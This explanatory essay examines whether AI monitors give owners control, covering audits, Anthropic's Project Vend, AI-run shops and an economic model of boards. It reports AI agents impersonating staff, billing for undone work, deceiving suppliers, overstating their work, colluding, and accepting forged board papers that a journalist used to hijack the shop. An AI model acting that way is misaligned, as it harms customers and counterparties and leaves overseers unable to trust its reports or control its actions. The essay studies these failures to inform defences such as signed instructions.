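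A company can make tampering visible by giving each record a code calculated from its contents and the previous record's code. Changing an old record then changes every later code, so an auditor who kept a copy of the latest one will notice. A matching code shows that nobody has altered the records since the auditor made the copy, but not that the records were true when they were written. If the AI recorded a payment for goods that never arrived, the code will still match.

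The auditor therefore still needs evidence from outside the company, such as a balance confirmed by the bank or a count of the stock in the warehouse. Even outside evidence often reaches the auditor through the company. WICPA's *PCAOB publishes guidance related to audit evidence amendments* (2025) explains that auditors must now evaluate the reliability of external information that a company gives them electronically. This requirement presumably covers a bank statement that the company's AI downloaded and passed on.

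### Who signs and who is liable

A person or an accounting firm signs the audit opinion, no matter how much of the work AI has done. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) states that "the human auditor is always accountable". In Britain, the firm and its Responsible Individual, the registered auditor in charge of the audit, are accountable. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* also requires a named person, not an AI, to sign. In 2024, the US PCAOB tightened its rule on when individual auditors are liable for their firm's violations (CFO Brew, 2024).

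An auditor who carelessly trusted a faulty AI tool might face a penalty from the regulator but owe individual shareholders no compensation. British courts have held since 1990 that an auditor generally owes its duty to the company and not to individual investors. American investors can sue under securities law, but the main anti-fraud rule requires them to show that the auditor knew of the misstatement or was reckless.

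Shareholders also can't tell how carefully the auditor used the tool, because the published opinion doesn't include that information. The auditor could report in it how many entries the software flagged and how many of those a person investigated. If a person had investigated 300 of 10,089 flagged entries, shareholders could ask the audit committee why before voting on whether to keep the auditor.

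## An AI supervisor over an AI-run shop

Unlike an auditor, who usually sees a manager's decisions months later, a supervisor can refuse them beforehand. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put one AI agent in charge of another that ran a small shop. The experiment, called Project Vend, is the closest thing so far to a direct test of using an AI to monitor an AI manager.

### The shop without a supervisor

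Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first version of the shop, a fridge and some baskets of snacks that Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, stocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, message the wholesaler, keep notes, change prices and chat with its customers, who were Anthropic's staff. It had instructions to make a profit.

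The shop lost money. Claudius quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, and sold them at a loss. It also gave Anthropic's staff 25% off, although they were nearly all of its customers. On an item bought for $8 and priced at $10, the discount would turn a $2 profit into a 50-cent loss. When a customer questioned the discount, Claudius announced that it would stop issuing discount codes, then brought them back within days.

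### What the AI chief executive approved

*Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic's December follow-up to its earlier report of the same name, describes the second version of the shop. Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, improved the tools and added an AI chief executive, named Seymour Cash, to supervise Claudius. Seymour Cash set targets such as selling 100 items in a week, received Claudius's reports and ruled on its requests to be lenient with customers. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

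Seymour approved 89% of these requests and refused more than 100. That rate alone doesn't prove Seymour was lax, since some requests were presumably reasonable, and Claudius may have stopped making the worst ones. The types of leniency are more informative, because after Seymour arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled.

A refund costs the shop the whole price of a sale, while a discount costs only part of it. Suppose a shop used to give 100 discounts of $3 and 10 refunds of $20 a month, at a total cost of $500. If it now gives 20 discounts and 30 refunds, the cost rises to $660, but a supervisor that tracked only discounts would report a large improvement. Anthropic reports how the numbers of discounts and refunds changed but not their dollar amounts, so the real cost could have risen or fallen.

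Seymour made simpler mistakes too. In one message, it reported revenue of $2,649.20 against a quarterly target of $15,000 but gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low. On some nights the two agents exchanged messages for hours about "eternal transcendence", until Anthropic changed their prompts.

The supervisor also missed some of the same problems as the shopkeeper. An employee proposed a contract that would fix the price of onions for January, and both agents were ready to go ahead until somebody told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Both agents ran on the same model, which Anthropic thinks is why they shared many blind spots.

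### Tools and procedures helped more

Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started making money in spite of Seymour. It assessed the main changes as follows:

| What Anthropic changed | Its assessment |
|---|---|
| Claudius had to check prices and delivery times before quoting them | Among the most effective changes |
| Better tools for researching products | Helped a lot |
| A separate agent took over custom merchandise | More successful than the chief executive |
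| Stronger instructions to the agents | Reduced unwise discounts and overnight chats |
| AI chief executive | Little help, possibly a hindrance |

The required checks worked without anyone having to judge whether a customer deserved a favour. Claudius could also see what it had paid for each item and collect payment before placing an order. But Seymour had to judge each request, and it was probably as inclined to please as Claudius. Anthropic suspects that training the models to be helpful made them do business like "a friend who just wants to be nice".

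These assessments come from the people who ran the experiment, and they didn't measure each change separately. The changes overlapped, and customers grew tired of asking for deals, so Seymour may have contributed little even to the 80% fall in discounts. Humans also still had a check on spending, because Claudius couldn't pay for anything without going through one. To isolate the supervisor's effect, Anthropic could have run two shops with the same model and tools, given only one a supervisor, and moved the supervisor to the other shop after a month.

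### The newsroom's forged board papers

In late 2025 Anthropic let journalists at the Wall Street Journal try both versions over three weeks. Claudius started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 at a time without approval, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*. The first version had no supervisor, and nearly 70 journalists could talk to it. In an article republished by To Vima, Joanna Stern of the Journal writes that Claudius cut every price to zero after one of her colleagues cited a made-up company rule. It was soon more than $1,000 in the red.

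After a week Anthropic brought in the newer model and Seymour. This worked for a while, as Seymour ended the free offer and Claudius rejected requests for lower prices. Then a reporter showed Claudius forged company papers, including minutes in which a board suspended Seymour's power to approve decisions and halted for-profit sales. Claudius told Seymour, which accepted the news after the two discussed it, and everything became free again.

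The supervisor learned from the agent it was supervising that it had lost its powers. Nothing in Stern's account suggests that the supervisor checked with Anthropic or Andon Labs, either of which could have exposed the forgery. The two companies said Claudius might have failed because its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, had filled up. Anthropic added that this model had fewer safeguards than the ones it sells. A larger context window might have helped Claudius keep its original aim in view, but it wouldn't have shown whether a board had met.

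The newsroom got a new model and a supervisor at the same time, so nobody can tell which caused the brief improvement. The journalists were also unusual customers because they were trying to break the shop for fun. But a fraudster who could gain millions from a forged instruction would have a stronger motive.

### How an agent can recognise its owner

False claims about a ballot proposal can sway public chatbots. A forged instruction can do more damage. If a fund's AI voting agent accepted a forged message announcing a client's new voting policy, it might cast all of that client's votes as the forger wished.

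Reading messages more carefully can't fully solve this, because a forger can copy the wording and layout of a genuine message and can keep trying. If an agent rejects 99% of forged instructions and 70 people each send it two, there is a 76% chance that at least one gets through, assuming the attempts are independent.

A digital signature is a better defence. The owner keeps a secret key, which software combines with an instruction to produce a code. Anyone can check the code with a matching public key, but only someone with the secret key can produce it. Changing a single word of the instruction makes the check fail. Ordinary software can run this check before the AI acts and block any unsigned change to the agent's goals, spending limits or supervisor, so the forged minutes would have had no effect, however persuasive they were.

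A valid signature shows only that somebody used the key. A thief might have used it, or a director might have signed something the board never agreed to. A company could reduce both risks by requiring signatures from three of its five directors. It could also give each instruction a number and an expiry date so that nobody can reuse an old one.

Someone also has to decide in advance who speaks for the owners. The part of Claudius's original instructions that Anthropic published included the line "You are the owner of a vending machine" and no mention of anyone who could overrule Claudius. Luna, the AI manager of a San Francisco shop that Andon Labs opened in 2026, told Sherwood News that it owned the shop and had a "board of advisers" at Andon Labs. An AI manager that thinks its owners are advisers may treat their orders as optional.

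Votes need the same protection. When Anthropic's staff were choosing a name for the AI chief executive, one employee claimed that an entire part of the company had voted for a particular name. Claudius accepted this without evidence, then announced that an employee had been elected the actual chief executive. The people running the experiment had to restore Seymour.

A later Andon Labs agent, Vendo, did better against a forgery. About 25 Fortune journalists tested it before a conference in June 2026. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Vendo rejected a request backed by a fake letter on hotel letterhead. Andon Labs' chief executive, Lukas Petersson, said in response that he was relieved it wasn't easy to get illegal goods from an AI. If the letter asked for such goods, Vendo might have refused even a genuine letter.

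Vendo also refused when a journalist asked it to shut itself down and hand control back to a human. That was reasonable if the journalist had no authority over it, but a real owner would need the same request to work. With signed instructions, Vendo could refuse the journalist and obey the owner.

An AI manager may not follow even a genuine instruction. Mona, the AI manager of a café that Andon Labs runs in Stockholm, posed as an employee in emails to alcohol-licensing officials because it reasoned that they would answer a human name faster. People told it to stop, but it did it again under another colleague's name, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. Owners should therefore keep their secret key where the AI manager can't use it.

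### AI-run businesses in 2026

Mona's café opened in mid-April with a budget of $21,000. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that by 12 May it had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000, some of it on setup. Mona arranged permits and advertised for staff, but it also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Andon Labs thought earlier orders had dropped out of Mona's context window.

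Andon Labs later replaced Google's Gemini with GPT-5.5 as the model behind Mona. Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) reports that the new version checked stock down to the box while most of the menu was unavailable. In November the café still had fewer than 10 purchases on most days. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that on many days the model cost as much to run as the café took in, or more. A business that small could hardly afford to run another model as a supervisor.

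Luna's shop had more at stake. Its owners gave it $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August Luna moved to dismiss a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after somebody reminded it of the policy it had written itself. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) adds that humans reviewed the decision and carried it out. By September the shop had no customers and was losing money fast, according to the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

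AI-run online businesses have done no better. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a trial in which seven models each got $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing and used about $2,800 worth of computing. One, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done, and the experimenters had to void the invoices.

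In a larger trial that ended in December, Andon Labs had three of the newest models start five businesses each, with $1,000 per business. All 15 lost money over 77 hours, a total of $2,742, as the results in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* show. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, gives the revenue and notes that the losses exclude the cost of running the models:

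| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra came first by spending little on advertising. It filed 21 requests for human help and turned away paying customers. Neon asked for less help, but twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms. An owner who left the $1,000 in the bank would have ended up with more money than any of the three, so a ranking by profit over three days mostly rewards caution. A supervisor that used this ranking would have preferred Astra to Fable, the only one of the three to find a steady flow of customers.

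Today's models would probably run Claudius's fridge much better than Claudius did. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation of a year in the vending business, GPT-6 Astra started with $500 and finished with an average of $15,515. But some of the profit may come from cheating. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models deceived suppliers. Opus made up price histories to use on them, and Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. A supervisor that checked only revenue and margins, the focus of many of Seymour's targets, would count any resulting profit as success.

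Neither of Anthropic's reports describes a supervisor that ran on a different model from the shopkeeper. Anthropic could test one without running another shop. It could take 500 of Claudius's past requests, add some illegal contracts and forged board decisions, and show them all to Seymour and to a supervisor built on another company's model. If the second supervisor caught the planted requests that Seymour approved, and didn't refuse many more of the legitimate ones, that would be a good reason to choose a different model for the supervisor.

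## A model of a board and a chief executive who both use AI

Seymour Cash could rule only on the requests that Claudius brought to it. Human directors have a similar problem, because they learn about many of the company's difficulties from the chief executive they are supposed to monitor. If she can take those difficulties to AI instead, the directors may learn less about how good she is. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, Ferreira and Li (2026) use a mathematical model to work out how shareholders would respond. They describe their paper as the first formal analysis of AI's effect on boards, and they don't test the model's predictions on real companies.

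### The risk of asking for help

The model has two periods. In each, the chief executive can make an effort to find a deal, such as an acquisition. Deals differ in difficulty and executives differ in knowledge, but nobody, including the executive, can observe either. She assesses the deal and then checks her answer. Without AI, she is right half the time, in which case the company earns 1. Otherwise she is stuck and can ask the board. The directors can solve any problem, but helping her takes time away from their routine compliance work, and with probability η that neglect costs the company as much as the deal earned. Asking the board therefore earns the company 1 with probability 1 − η and nothing otherwise.

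An executive who asks for help reveals that she was stuck. An executive who solved her first problem has a two-thirds chance of solving the next one. One who got stuck has a one-third chance, and a new hire has a one-half chance, so the board would do better to replace anyone who asks. If she keeps quiet, the board never hears about the deal and she keeps her job, though she probably loses her bonus.

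Shareholders can reduce her fear by choosing directors who are reluctant to dismiss her. In the model, they choose π, the probability that the board will be willing to replace her. Ferreira and Li call this probability monitoring intensity and interpret a high π as an independent board. When π is below 1, the board sometimes keeps a weak executive even though a better one is available. Shareholders accept this because the lower risk of dismissal persuades her to bring her problems to the board. The idea that friendly boards can serve shareholders goes back to Adams and Ferreira (2007).

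| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| π | Probability that the board will replace an executive who asks for help | Owners choose it |
| η | Probability that the board's help fails to earn anything | 0.4 |
| B | What the job is worth to her in each period, apart from pay | 0.048 |
| c | What the effort of finding a deal costs her | 0.02 |
| κ | Probability that AI alone solves a problem she can't | 0, then 0.2 |
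| α | How much AI multiplies her own knowledge | 1, then 1.5 |
| β | How much AI multiplies the board's chance of success | 1, then 1.2 |
| λ | Probability that AI lets the board discover her problem by itself | Makes no difference |

### The owners' choice without AI

Owners also set a bonus, *w*, which she receives if the first deal pays off. Two conditions limit what they can do. First, when she is stuck, she must find asking at least as good as keeping quiet:

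**(1 − η)w + (1 − π)B ≥ B**

The left side is her expected bonus with the board's help, plus the value of the job if she keeps it. The right side is the value of keeping the job for certain.

Second, finding a deal must be worth the effort, which simplifies to:

**(2 − η)w − πB ≥ 2c**

A larger bonus encourages effort, but more monitoring discourages it, because an executive who never finds a deal never has to admit that she is stuck.

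At the example's values, owners do best when both conditions hold exactly. The first then gives πB = (1 − η)w. Putting that into the second gives w = 2c, or 0.04, and therefore:

**π = (1 − η) × 2c / B = 0.6 × 0.04 / 0.048 = 0.50**

At this point the board's help adds 0.024 to the chief executive's expected bonus, which equals her expected loss from a 50% chance of losing a job worth 0.048.

Owners could get more monitoring by paying the chief executive a larger bonus. To keep her talking to a board that always replaced weak executives, they would have to double the bonus to 0.08. This would cost them about 0.032, while the better replacements would bring in only about 0.017.

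### AI as another place to ask

Now the executive has an AI system that can solve some problems by itself. Its advice is private and nearly free, and the company cannot stop her from using it or tell whether she has. *GPT Adoption and the Impact of Disclosure Policies* (2025) calls undisclosed use of AI at work "shadow adoption", though it is about professional service firms, not chief executives.

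With κ = 0.2, the AI could solve about 45% of all deals but only 20% of those she can't, because those tend to be harder. The board is still the better adviser, with a 60% chance of success. But keeping quiet now gives her a 20% chance of the bonus as well as a secure job, so the first condition becomes:

**(1 − η)w + (1 − π)B ≥ κw + B**

If owners left the bonus at 0.04, they would have to cut π from 0.50 to 0.33 to keep the chief executive seeking the better advice. With less risk of dismissal, she would make the effort for a smaller bonus, so owners would cut the bonus too. The smaller bonus gives her less reason to seek the advice, so π has to fall further, settling at 0.28 with a bonus of 0.033.

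Ferreira and Li extend the formula to cover AI that improves the executive and the board:

**w = 2cα / (2α − 1 + κ)**

**π = (β(1 − η) − κ) × w / B**

They give 0.50 as the result for the case without AI. The other results below come from putting numbers into their formulas. The values of κ and α come from their graphs, and β = 1.2 is an example added here.

| Who has AI | Bonus | π | Chance that she is dismissed | Owners' expected profit over two periods |
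|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.040 | 0.50 | 25% | 1.565 |
| Executive, κ = 0.2 | 0.033 | 0.28 | 14% | 1.563 |
| Executive, κ = 0.2 and α = 1.5 | 0.027 | 0.23 | 8% | 1.700 |
| Executive as above, and board with β = 1.2 | 0.027 | 0.30 | 10% | 1.778 |

In the second row, the executive never uses the AI in place of the board. The damage comes from her having the option, because it leads owners to weaken monitoring just enough that she still prefers to ask the directors. A researcher who counted how often executives consult AI instead of their boards could find no cases and wrongly conclude that AI had made no difference.

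The chief executive doesn't gain from the weaker monitoring either, because lower pay exactly offsets her greater job security. Owners lose about 0.1% of their profit in this example. Ferreira and Li are right that this kind of AI destroys value in their model, but the example gives no reason to think the loss is large.

Better AI would weaken monitoring further. At κ = 0.4, π is 0.12, and it reaches zero at κ = 0.6, where AI is as good an adviser as the board. Beyond that point, a stuck executive has no reason to ask the directors for advice, so they can't learn anything about her from her requests.

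These results assume that she has no time to check the AI's answer before deciding whether to go to the board. In an appendix, Ferreira and Li let her check it. She then tries the AI first and goes to the directors only if it fails, so she no longer has to choose between them. At κ = 0.2, this raises π from 0.28 to 0.42. But when the AI solves her problem, the directors can't tell her apart from an executive who solved it herself. A stuck executive keeps her job 50% of the time without AI, 72% with AI if she can't check its answers, and 67% if she can. Being able to check restores most of the lost monitoring but only about a quarter of the lost turnover.

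### Why owners may still come out ahead

AI can also make the executive better at her job. With α = 1.5, she solves two-thirds of deals herself, up from half. The company earns the full value of those deals without using the directors' time, and owners can pay her less because her effort succeeds more often. Profit rises by almost 9% between the second and third rows of the table, even though the smaller bonus forces owners to cut monitoring again.

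The weaker monitoring still has a downside. An executive who gets stuck even with this AI has the same one-third chance of solving the next problem as before, but a new hire's chance has risen from one-half to two-thirds. Replacing a weak executive is therefore worth twice as much to owners, but they do it less often. In Ferreira and Li's model, the productivity gains always outweigh this loss.

AI's overall effect on owners depends on the kind of help it mainly provides. In ECGI's *AI in the Boardroom*, Ferreira gives the example of an executive considering an acquisition. She used to draw on the directors' experience to judge strategic fit and risk, but AI now gives her summaries and scenarios, so she may feel less need to involve them early. The company may make better acquisitions if the AI improves her judgement. But if it merely replaces the directors' advice with something slightly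 worse, the company gains little and the directors know less about how she reached her decision.

### Giving the directors AI too

Directors could use AI to give better advice, or to finish compliance work faster and have more time for advice. Either would raise β. Raising β by a fifth increases the board's chance of success from 60% to 72%, but π only recovers from 0.23 to 0.30.

Monitoring, π, doesn't recover fully because it depends on the board's lead over AI as an adviser, β(1 − η) − κ, multiplied by the bonus. If AI improves the executive's software and the board equally, the lead stays the same but the bonus falls, so monitoring falls. Suppose that, starting from a world without AI, the board's chance of success rises from 60% to 70% and κ rises from 0 to 0.1. The lead is still 0.6, but π drops from 0.50 to 0.45.

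Monitoring increases only if the lead grows by a larger percentage than the bonus shrinks. That could happen if AI's main effect were to take over the board's compliance work. If the board's chance of success rose to 70% and the executive got nothing, π would rise to 0.58.

In the table's third row, the executive already has a great deal of help. To bring π back to 0.50, β would have to be 1.8, so the board would have to succeed 108% of the time, which is impossible. Better advice from the board also makes it matter less who the chief executive is, because the directors can rescue most deals that a weak one can't handle. If AI improves their advice in both periods, then once they succeed more than about 86% of the time, owners gain less from replacing her than they must pay to compensate her for the risk, and they would choose no monitoring at all. The highest π that board AI can achieve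 in this example is about 0.37.

Other parameters would give other limits, but Ferreira doubts that AI will favour boards strongly anyway. He argues that executives use it every day, while most independent directors work part-time. Ferreira and Li cite a large international survey in which top executives' use of AI rose by more than 50% in 2025 and chief executives used it more often than other executives. This supports his claim about executives. It is less certain that working part-time puts directors at a disadvantage, since people with little time may gain the most from software that reads board papers for them.

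### Why finding out more changes nothing

AI could also help directors investigate. Ferreira and Li suppose that with probability λ the board discovers both the deal and whether the executive can handle it, without her telling anyone. In the model, this has no effect on her willingness to speak up, her pay or π.

Call the value to her of asking for help A, and the value of keeping quiet S. If the board discovers the problem, it treats her exactly as if she had asked. It helps with the deal, she may earn her bonus, and a tough board replaces her. So keeping quiet is now worth S with probability 1 − λ and A with probability λ, and she asks for help if:

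**A ≥ (1 − λ)S + λA**

Subtracting λA from both sides leaves (1 − λ)A ≥ (1 − λ)S. For any λ below 1, this is the same as A ≥ S, so λ doesn't affect her choice. If she prefers keeping quiet, the chance of discovery doesn't change her mind, because being discovered leaves her no worse off than speaking up would have.

The result depends on the assumption that a contract can't punish the chief executive for concealment, even when the board can prove it. Ferreira and Li acknowledge that such penalties would make her more willing to talk. They rule the penalties out because the problems that reach a chief executive are too complex to specify in a contract beforehand.

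This assumption matters a great deal. In the case of κ = 0.2 and no other AI, suppose the contract cancelled the chief executive's bonus and ended her job whenever the board proved she had hidden a problem. With π at 0.50 and a bonus of 0.04, asking for help is worth 0.048 to her and keeping quiet is worth 0.056. A one-in-seven chance of losing everything would reduce the value of keeping quiet to 0.048, the same as asking for help. So with a penalty this severe, even a modest ability to prove concealment would restore all the lost monitoring.

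Such a penalty would be hard to apply fairly. An executive who didn't take a deal to the board may have been hiding her ignorance, or she may have thought the deal too minor. If boards sometimes punished executives who had made the second judgment, cautious executives would bring them every deal, and directors would waste time on deals the executives could have handled alone. Records of what an executive asked the company's AI might help distinguish the two cases, but she could use a private account instead.

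### Severance pay and other assumptions

Owners could also ease her fear of dismissal by offering severance pay. Ferreira and Li show that without AI, if severance pay had no limit, owners in this example would compensate her for losing the job and set π to 1. An executive who loses nothing from dismissal has no reason to hide her problems. The same reasoning should hold with AI, as long as the board gives better advice.

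The entire conflict in the model therefore depends on a cap on severance. Ferreira and Li excluded severance payments in their April version. The August version allows them up to a limit and gives reasons for the limit, including American taxes on large payoffs and proxy advisers' guidelines against them. Those guidelines aim to protect shareholders, but in this model they make it more expensive to dismiss a weak executive. An AI adviser that applied them strictly would have the same effect.

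Another reason for the cap is that generous severance attracts charlatans, who know they can't do the job but would take it for the payoff. Owners can safely offer more severance when it is harder to pass as a qualified candidate, but AI may make this easier. Ferreira and Li cite research in which generative AI made screening 4 to 9% less accurate, because less qualified people used it to sound like experts. If owners have to offer less severance as a result, monitoring could fall even at a company whose chief executive never uses AI.

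The model also assumes that a stuck executive knows she is stuck. In experiments by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, which Ferreira and Li also cite, people with access to AI advice largely stopped saying "I don't know". They were right less often but felt much more confident. A chief executive who reacted this way wouldn't go to the board, however friendly the directors were, because she wouldn't see a problem. In that case, the board's ability to investigate might be valuable after all.

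Chen and Han (2026), whose model Ferreira and Li summarise, reach a similarly pessimistic conclusion for a different reason. Their chief executive is biased towards certain decisions, and AI gives her more detailed and precise information, which gives her more scope to act on that bias. Companies can rewrite her contract, but doing so is costly, so adopting AI may lower profits. In Ferreira and Li's model, the executive has no such bias and only wants to keep her job.

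To test the model's predictions, researchers would need to find companies where the chief executive's use of AI changed for reasons unrelated to the rest of the business. If the model is right, boards at those companies should become less independent, and executives should receive less incentive pay and lose their jobs less often. Simply comparing companies with and without AI wouldn't test this, because AI also changes how productive everyone else is.

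### If the manager is itself an AI

Ferreira and Li briefly consider AI that finds deals by itself. When it finds only a few, owners increase the bonus and monitoring because they want the executive to search for deals herself rather than leave the work to the AI. Once the AI is good enough, they stop paying for her effort, and the bonus and monitoring fall to zero. The executive is still human, so the model doesn't cover a company run by an AI manager.

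Much of the conflict could disappear in such a company. An AI manager has no salary to lose and may place no value on keeping its position. If B is zero, it loses nothing by being dismissed, and owners can replace it whenever they find something better. But a bonus wouldn't motivate it either, so it has no incentive to ask for help. Whether it asks depends on its training and instructions. Owners could require it to refer certain decisions, much as Anthropic made Claudius check prices before quoting them.

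An AI manager may still hide problems for other reasons. If its training gave it a tendency to avoid being replaced, that tendency would act like a positive B. In tests where nobody had threatened them with dismissal, agents have also overstated how much work they did.

Replacing an AI manager also differs from replacing a human executive. In the model, a new executive is better on average because she is a new draw from the pool of candidates. A new copy of the same AI model would have the same weaknesses as the one it replaced, so owners would have to switch to a different AI model to gain anything.

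Logs could make concealment easier to prove. An owner who can see every question an AI manager asked other systems, and every deal it dropped, may be able to show that the manager was stuck and told nobody. λ would then matter, provided the owner had someone to penalise, which would usually be the company that supplies the AI. That company might also control the logs.

The supplier may fear dismissal too, since it earns fees only while its system runs the business. Those fees play the role of B. If owners tend to cancel the contract when the AI asks for help too often, the supplier has a reason to train it to ask less. Owners could offer a fee for early cancellation, which would work like severance pay but avoid the tax rules on executives' payoffs. They would have to vet suppliers carefully, because a large enough fee would attract some whose systems couldn't run a business.

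## Whether a further agent gives owners more control

Every AI monitor adds at least one party between owners and managers, namely whoever builds or runs it. Whether owners gain control depends on who instructs the monitor, what it reads, and whether owners would notice its mistakes and could remove it. In the table, "owner" means the person whose money is at stake, so a fund's owners are its savers.

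| Monitor | Who instructs it | What it mainly reads | Would the owner notice a mistake? | Can the owner reverse or dismiss it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan's Proxy IQ | JPMorgan | Company filings | No | Only by selling the fund |
| Llama applying ISS's guidelines | ISS and whoever writes the prompt | Both sides' arguments on the ballot | Anyone can rerun it, but a disagreement doesn't show who is wrong | Whoever runs it can ignore it |
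| Model trained on share prices | Its designers | Past votes, share prices and company figures | Only after hundreds of close votes | Whoever runs it can ignore it |
| Personal AI representative | The investor, through a prompt the fund writes | Her answers and the proposal | Only if the fund shows her the right votes | In principle, but nobody has tried it |
| Standing instruction | The shareholder once, then the board | The board's recommendation | Only if she reads the ballot | Yes, before the polls close |
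| Public chatbot in a proxy fight | The investor and the developer | Mostly material from the two sides | Sometimes, if she asks again | Yes, she casts the vote |
| AI tools in an audit | The audit firm | Mostly the company's records | Rarely | She can vote against the auditor, but can't choose its tools |
| AI chief executive of a shop | Anthropic | The shopkeeper's reports | Yes | Yes |
| Board in Ferreira and Li's model | Directors whom the owners choose | What the chief executive tells it | Not if she stays silent | Owners can choose tougher directors |

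A good monitor can raise the value of an owner's shares without giving her any control over them. Of the owners in the table, Anthropic probably had the most control over its monitor, although that monitor, Seymour Cash, was probably the worst and believed forged papers. Anthropic ran the experiment, could read the agents' messages and changed whatever wasn't working. Proxy IQ may be an excellent monitor, but a saver at JPMorgan can't tell, and she couldn't do much about it if it were poor.

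So far, intermediaries have gained most of the control. JPMorgan took some back from the proxy advisers, and a fund that reran ISS's guidelines could do the same. Individuals instruct the monitor in only three rows of the table. One of those is an untested design, and in another the board makes the decision.

Most of the monitors still depend on what management writes. The clearest exception is the model trained on share prices, but its results are too noisy for an owner to judge.

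### Who monitors the monitor

The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz studied this problem in 1972 in people who work as a team, such as two men lifting heavy cargo into a truck. Nobody can tell from the loaded truck how hard each man worked, so both are tempted to slack. *Cheung on Alchian and Demsetz* (2015) explains that team members won't monitor each other because watching a colleague takes effort and the watcher gets only a small part of the benefit. The team can appoint a monitor, but the monitor may slack too.

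Alchian and Demsetz's answer was to let the monitor hire and fire, and keep whatever profit is left after paying everybody else. They called this person the "residual claimant" (Essential Scholars, 2023). In a listed company, the shareholders are the residual claimants, but each has too small a claim to do the monitoring.

An AI monitor doesn't need a share of the profit to read page 90 of a document as carefully as page 1, but owners also can't use money to make it more careful. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) argues that AI agents often fail because they lack competence, whereas the usual remedies for human agents address motivation. Giving an AI a desire for money so that owners could reward it would create the conflict of interest that those remedies are meant to solve.

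The people who choose and configure the AI do respond to money, so Alchian and Demsetz's question of who monitors the monitor now applies to them. A fund manager who keeps $25,000 of a $25 million gain has little reason to spend $100,000 on testing the AI monitor, even if the fund's savers would want the testing done.

Douglas Diamond's 1984 paper *Financial Intermediation and Delegated Monitoring* explains when investors should share a monitor. Suppose *m* investors would each have to spend *K* to monitor a company themselves. If they appoint one monitor, they pay *K* once, plus a delegation cost *D* to make sure the monitor does its job. Sharing is cheaper if:

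**K + D < mK**

Shared monitoring must also cost less than the harm from not monitoring at all. With a million owners and $60 of reading time each, separate monitoring would cost $60 million, so sharing would be cheaper even if *D* were $50 million. If an AI can do the reading for five cents, separate monitoring costs only $50,000. Owners then have much less reason to share a monitor, unless checking it is very cheap. Each could run their own AI, but if most of them pick the same model, they are still sharing a monitor, and they haven't appointed anyone to check it.

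Diamond's example of a shared monitor is a bank that lends to many borrowers, promises its depositors a fixed payment, and suffers if it can't pay. If the borrowers' results are independent of each other, good and bad loans average out, so a diligent bank can nearly always pay. Depositors therefore don't have to watch its lending decisions, and *D* becomes small.

AI monitors don't fit this solution well. A depositor notices when the bank fails to pay her, but a shareholder receives nothing that would reveal a bad vote. The mistakes may not average out either. Suppose a monitor gets 5% of 1,000 votes wrong. If the mistakes are independent, there will nearly always be between 35 and 65 of them, and a sample of votes will give a good estimate of the error rate. If they all come from misreading one clause, the monitor might get every vote right one year and 50 wrong the next, after 50 companies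 adopt the clause.

### When the monitor and the manager cooperate

Jean Tirole added the possibility of bribery in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986). In his model, a supervisor sometimes finds evidence about a worker that the owner would want. The supervisor can hide this evidence but can't forge it. Suppose the worker is a manager who would lose $1 million if the supervisor reported the evidence. The manager would pay up to $1 million to prevent the report, so the owner has to offer the supervisor at least that much for it or reduce what the manager stands to lose. The possibility of collusion therefore leaves the owner worse off even if no one pays a bribe.

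An AI supervisor has no bank account, which removes the simplest kind of bribe. Owners can also test copies of it. They could give 1,000 copies the same incriminating invoice, each with a different excuse from the manager, and count how many report it. A human supervisor would soon realise that he was being tested, but a fresh copy has no memory of earlier tests. The result is useful only if the model can't distinguish the test from real work, since it might behave better in a test it recognises.

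In other respects, an AI monitor is worse than the supervisor in Tirole's model. It can report checks that it never made, so the owner can't assume that its evidence is genuine. The manager may not need to bribe it if a forged document or a well-worded note can influence it for free. Money can still influence the company that supplies the monitor, and the manager's company may be one of its biggest customers.

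Two AI systems might also cooperate without payment. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reported in August that supposedly isolated agents had communicated and acted together. Owners who use one AI to watch another should therefore control and record what the two send each other.

### When two checks make the same mistake

A monitor can miss the same faults as the manager without any collusion. Suppose each misses 20 out of 100 faults. If their misses are independent, the monitor will catch 16 of the 20 that the manager missed, and 4 will get past both. Now suppose the monitor automatically repeats 10 of the manager's misses and also misses 2 of the other 10. Then 12 faults get past both, three times as many, although each system still misses 20 out of 100.

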